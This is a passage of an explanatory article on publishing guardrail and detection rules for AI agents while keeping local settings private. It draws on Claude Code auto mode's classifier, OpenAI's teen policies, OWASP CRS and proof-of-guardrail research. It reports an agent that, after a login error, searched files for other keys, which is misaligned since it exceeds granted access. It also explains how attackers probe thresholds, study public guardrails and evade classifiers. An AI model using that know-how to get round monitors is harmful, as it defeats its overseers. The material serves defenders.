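The example rule that Goodtech gives for Project Quarry splits easily. In simplified notation (not Quarry's own language), the public part might be:

```
Alert if an agent
  reads a file in $SECRET_PATHS
  and sends a request to an address outside $TRUSTED_DOMAINS
  within $WINDOW steps

Defaults
  $SECRET_PATHS      common names for files of passwords and keys
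  $TRUSTED_DOMAINS   empty
  $WINDOW            4
```

An invented hospital would then keep this part to itself:

```
$SECRET_PATHS      the defaults, plus /srv/pharmacy/keys
$TRUSTED_DOMAINS   records.hospital.example, backup.supplier.example
$WINDOW            7
```

The publisher has to choose the defaults carefully, because some users will never change them. If `$SECRET_PATHS` were empty, the rule would never raise an alert, and a busy administrator might assume that nothing was wrong. With an empty `$TRUSTED_DOMAINS`, the rule would instead raise an alert for every outside request soon after a secret read, which is annoying enough that somebody will fill in the list.

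The hospital chose seven steps to suit its own agents and has no reason to publish the number. But it shouldn't rely on keeping the number secret, since a few probes would reveal it. The folder and the trusted addresses are harder to guess than the number and more useful to an attacker. Even so, the hospital should limit what its agents can send to those addresses, in case somebody learns them.

### Claude Code's shared template

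Anthropic divides the rules for Claude Code's auto mode along similar lines. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's instructions as a template with three slots. The template is the same for every customer and covers how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. The slots hold the trusted environment, the actions to block and the exceptions. Anthropic fills them with conservative defaults, including more than twenty rules that block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage or disabling logs.

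Most of the lists of trusted destinations start empty, as in the hospital's rule. For sensitive systems, Anthropic supplies a broad guess instead. The classifier treats any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive until the customer lists the actual sensitive systems, so the rule is useful before anyone has configured it.

Customers who add their own rules can include the word `$defaults` in their list. Claude Code inserts Anthropic's rules at that point and updates them with each release. Without `$defaults`, the customer's list replaces Anthropic's, so someone who meant to add one block rule could discard every built-in rule in Anthropic's list. Customers can check which rules are in force by running a command that prints them.

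Anthropic advises customers to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer, naming their code repositories, storage buckets, internal services and the places where they keep sensitive data. This description helps the classifier, but it would also be very useful to an intruder. Claude Code doesn't read these settings from a project's own folder because, according to Anthropic, a stranger could otherwise use a repository to add exceptions. The restriction also makes users less likely to publish the description along with their code, as many did with their "don't ask again" files.

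Anthropic also published test results for the defaults. The full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Nine missed cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they are a reason for customers not to rely on the defaults alone. A hospital that fills in the slots will change both error rates, so it needs to run its own tests.

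### OpenAI's policies for teenage users

In March 2026 OpenAI released six safety policies for developers whose products have teenage users. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists their subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote the policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, its openly released classifier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that this model reads the developer's policy each time it judges a text, instead of learning one policy in training. A developer can therefore change the rules without retraining the model.

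OpenAI says the policies draw on its internal experience but don't cover all its internal policies or safeguards. It encourages developers to adapt them, translate them and extend them to cover other risks. Because OpenAI wrote a separate version for the public, a gap in the public version is only weak evidence of a gap in ChatGPT's safeguards.

A small developer who uses the policies unchanged is more exposed than OpenAI, because an attacker can test attacks on the same model and policy. Editing the policies helps only if it changes which requests get through, and adding a paragraph about the developer's own product may leave most of the gaps open. The developer can still be better off overall, because a home-made policy could easily have had more gaps than the public one. Many developers had been starting from scratch, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a charity that advised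 OpenAI on the policies.

### Writing tests without real logs

The easiest way to get a test case is to copy the log of a real alert, but logs can contain secrets. OWASP CRS gives the example of a website user whose password is `/bin/bash`, the name of a common program. Every time they log in, the firewall raises a false alarm and writes the password in its log. The log of an agent's session could expose much more, since it may include whole files.

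Blacking out names and passwords may not be enough, because the sequence of tools and the times of day can also identify an organisation. It is safer to invent a session from the rule itself. With the public defaults, the secret-read rule needs at least four tests:

- An agent reads `/demo/secrets/key.txt` and then contacts `upload.example`. The rule should raise an alert.
- The agent does the same, but `upload.example` is on the trusted list. There should be no alert.
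- The agent contacts the address on the fourth step after reading the file. The rule should raise an alert.
- The agent contacts it on the fifth step. There should be no alert.

InnerWarden asks contributors to its *ATR*, a small collection in the style of Agent Threat Rules, for tests that should match and tests that shouldn't.

Even an invented test can reveal a private setting. If the hospital wrote the last two tests with its own settings, readers could infer from an alert on the seventh step and none on the eighth that its window is seven steps. It should publish tests that use the public defaults and keep a second, private set for its own configuration.

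A rule's own tests rarely reveal its gaps, so the owner should also run the rule privately on real logs and publish only the totals, as Anthropic did with its 10,000 actions.

Bug reports can leak logs as well. OWASP CRS's *Support* page asks people who report a false alarm in public to include the relevant parts of their firewall's log. They would be wise to reproduce the problem with an invented request first. The project's public test site makes this fairly easy, since anyone can try a request against the rules there without installing a firewall (OWASP CRS, *CRS Sandbox Security Policy*, 2026).

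### Checking what the release still reveals

A rule's wording can identify its owner even after the local values are removed. If a hospital publishes a rule about an obscure payroll program, readers will guess that the hospital uses it. A comment such as "added after the March incident" also reveals that there was an incident in March. Before release, someone who doesn't know the organisation's systems should read the text and write down everything they can infer about those systems.

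The exceptions need the same check. In one of OWASP CRS's examples, an administrator turns off a rule about the programming language PHP because the site doesn't use PHP. An attacker who reads a few dozen exceptions like that will have a fairly good description of the site.

Some exceptions are still worth sharing, because thousands of sites run the same software and get the same false alarms. OWASP CRS distributes packages of exceptions for popular programs such as WordPress and Drupal. Its *CVE-2021-35368 CRS request body bypass* (2021) describes a fault in the Drupal package. Part of the package was active even for people who had never switched it on, and some of its exceptions stopped the firewall from inspecting certain requests. When the developers tried to fix this, they couldn't reproduce the false alarms the exceptions were meant to prevent or remember why they had turned inspection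 off. They deleted those exceptions and asked Drupal users to contact them if they got new false alarms.

The developers hoped that the communities behind Drupal and the other programs would help maintain the packages, but very few people contributed. A publisher should assume that few people will help maintain its own shared exceptions. Each exception needs a written reason, a test that shows the false alarm it prevents, and a date for review.

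The edit history also needs checking, because Git keeps deleted values. Starting a new repository with the cleaned text is safer, but outside reviewers then lose the record of why each rule changed. Short explanations can replace most of that record. For example, Cisco's specification for flaw-hunting agents explains the reason for each of its eleven fixed principles, each based on a failure in Cisco's own system. Cisco says it had already fixed those failures.

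The timing of later rule changes can reveal problems in the systems behind them. If the hospital publishes a new rule about its backup software the day after an outage, readers will conclude that the software was involved. Releasing changes monthly hides the timing, but an urgent fix can't wait for the end of the month.

### Choosing readers and dates

The hospital might divide its version of the secret-read rule among three sets of readers:

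| Part | Anyone | Other hospitals in a sharing group | The hospital's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Window | Default of four steps | The range that members have found workable | Seven steps |
| Secret folders | Common examples | Common examples, plus those of medical software that many members use | The full list |
| Trusted addresses | An empty list | An empty list | The full list, with the reason for each entry |
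| Exception for the nightly backup | A warning that backup jobs may raise alerts | The kind of job that members exempt | The exact exemption and who approved it |
| Tests | Invented sessions | Invented sessions based on recent attacks | Results on real logs |

Security teams often mark restricted documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the incident-response association FIRST maintains. TLP:RED restricts a document to its named recipients. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits that sharing to the organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community but not in public, and TLP:CLEAR puts no limit on sharing. The hospital could use TLP:AMBER for its tests based on recent attacks and TLP:RED for the auditor's copy.

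The labels prevent honest mistakes, which probably cause many leaks, but they don't encrypt anything or stop a dishonest recipient. It can be hard even to tell whether a group has leaked, as the suspicions about Microsoft's early-warning programme show. A label also stays in force until the owner changes it, so a TLP:AMBER rule may stay restricted for years after the attack is widely known. Writing a review date beside the label would help.

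An owner can also tell some readers early that a fix is coming without revealing the flaw. In 2021, OWASP CRS notified companies that build its rules into their products a week before it released its Drupal fix, and everyone else two days before. The notices announced a security release, which gave people time to schedule the update. If one of the companies had leaked the first notice, attackers would have learned that a flaw existed but would still have had to find it.

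Delaying publication offers little protection when a rule describes a prompt-injection trick that has no fix. The owner could instead publish a broader rule that covers the behaviour without giving the trick's wording.

### Versions and private reports

Every release should have a number, so that users who report a problem can identify the rules they were running. Numbers also matter when the owner supports several versions at once. OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) announced fixes for the same two serious flaws in three branches on one day. One of the flaws let attackers get past about 159 rules at every paranoia level. If the project had fixed only the newest branch, attackers could have compared it with the older ones to find the flaws that remained.

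In the two older branches, the fix for that flaw was on by default, so users who installed the update were protected, but those who got new false alarms could turn it off for a while. The same release restored a correction to two rules. Developers had lost the correction without noticing when they merged conflicting edits. A test for it, run before every release, would probably have caught the mistake.

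Local copies can also become outdated. Claude Code has a command that drafts a description of the user's environment from their project and recent sessions. The command writes out the built-in environment entries in full instead of using `$defaults`, so later changes to those entries won't reach that user automatically.

Publishers also need a private way for people to report evasions. OWASP CRS takes most of these reports in public, but asks for an email, encrypted or not, if attackers are already using the evasion. It then publishes the details with the fix. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) credits the person who reported the flaw and names the versions that fix it.

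It would be safer for publishers of agent guardrails to ask for private reports of anything that gets past the unmodified defaults, whether or not attackers are using it yet. Fixing a guardrail may take much longer than fixing a website firewall, and a public report would expose every user in the meantime. The publisher should promise a disclosure date, because otherwise embarrassing reports could stay private indefinitely.

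Private testing can also show whether a repair works. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode before it became the default. Apollo shared only some of its successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If Apollo had shared every attack, nobody could have told whether Anthropic had fixed the general weakness or only blocked those particular attacks.

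### Decoy credentials as a changeable secret

Detection rules have no secret key, but an owner can add decoy credentials, which work much like one. These are false passwords or access keys that no legitimate program uses. The public rule would be "alert if anyone tries to use or send a value in `$DECOYS`", and each organisation would generate its own decoys and choose where to put them. An attacker can read the rule without learning which credentials are false. If the list leaks, the owner can replace every decoy in minutes, just as Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy to change.

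Suppose a folder holds five real keys and five decoys that look just like them. A thief who tries one at random has a 50% chance of raising an alert, and a thief who tries three has about a 92% chance. Although there are only 252 ways to choose which five of the ten are decoys, far fewer than the number of possible keys for a modern cipher, a thief can't test each possibility in turn, because trying a single decoy raises the alert.

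Decoys would also catch agents that go wrong without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other keys to try. If it had tried a decoy key, its owner would have known at once.

Decoy keys have several weaknesses. An attacker who can see which key the payroll program uses will take that one and leave the decoys. The alert may come only when the thief tries a decoy, after taking the real keys. An agent that can read the list of decoys could reveal it, so the list has to be stored where the agent can't read it. Decoys also do nothing against someone who wants forbidden answers from a chatbot, because that doesn't involve stealing a credential.

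### Proving that a guardrail ran

A customer who reads a published ruleset still has to trust that the service applies it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that provides evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can sign a statement about the program running inside it. It works as follows:

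1. The developer loads a public program, which contains the guardrail, into the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The developer adds the private agent. The public program controls everything that goes in and out of it.
3. For each reply, the protected area signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the user's message and the reply.
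4. The user computes the fingerprints independently and checks that they match and that the signature is genuine.

The system detected every attempt to alter the guardrail, the signed document or the reply. It made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing added a tenth of a second. The computer cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one that could run the same agent. Users also have to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to run the protected area honestly.

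The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

This system hides the agent but requires a public guardrail, so the hospital would expose its local values if it put them in the guardrail. It could instead load them privately with the agent. Users would then know that the public pattern had run, but not whether the private list of trusted addresses included every address on the internet. The public program could partly address this by rejecting any list with more than, say, 50 addresses.

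Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do better. They show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) proposes turning a policy into a set of equations and having the agent prove, before each action, that the action satisfies them. In one example, an agent with a clearance from 1 to 4 must prove that its clearance is at least as high as the level of the data it wants to record, while keeping its internal state private. But *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), which describes a working system of the same general kind, points out that the Aegis results came from a simulation with assumed proof times.

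Proving that a private classifier ran is harder. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the provider usually publishes a commitment, which is a sealed fingerprint of the model's private parameters, and then proves that parameters matching it produced each answer. As the paper's title suggests, the committed parameters may be computationally trivial. A guardrail's owner could likewise commit to a classifier that approves everything, and every proof would still be valid. An auditor would have to test the committed classifier first. The proofs could then show that the owner was still running it.

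The method isn't practical for large models yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and that the extra time and computing power they would require for the most advanced models is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. Proofs for a rule as small as the secret-read pattern need far less computation, so they may become practical for firewall rules well before they do for classifiers.

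### Signs of a leak or an evasion

An owner can make leaks easier to trace by giving each member of a sharing group a slightly different copy of the rules. One hospital's copy might list an invented web address that appears in no other copy. If a stranger later contacts that address, the owner knows whose copy to ask about. The method works better against carelessness than collusion, because two members who compare their copies can find the difference and remove it.

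Public tests can also serve as a warning. If a path from the published examples, such as `/demo/secrets/key.txt`, appears in a live session, someone is probably trying out those examples, though it may only be a curious employee.

The publisher can also tell users what an evasion would look like in their logs, so they can check for one themselves. When OWASP CRS released its Drupal fix, it knew of no attacks, but it listed some Drupal addresses and advised people who didn't run Drupal to look for successful requests to those addresses.

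Attackers who learn a threshold may cluster their activity just beyond it. Suppose the hospital's agents normally make about 100 outside requests a week on the eighth step after reading a secret, one step outside its seven-step window. That number would usually vary by about ten by chance. If it jumped to 160 soon after someone leaked the auditor's copy, the hospital should look at those requests, although a new program could also cause the increase.

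The hospital can see this only if it records events that don't raise alerts. OWASP CRS already lets a site log matches for the rules of a higher paranoia level while blocking only on those of a lower one. The project designed this to help sites find false alarms before they move to stricter blocking. The hospital could similarly log matches within a window of 20 steps but raise alerts only for those within seven.

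A sudden lack of alerts is harder to interpret. If a rule that used to catch 20 attempts a month catches none, attackers may have lost interest or found a way round it, or an update may have broken the rule. Running the invented tests against the live guardrail every night would at least show whether the rule still works.
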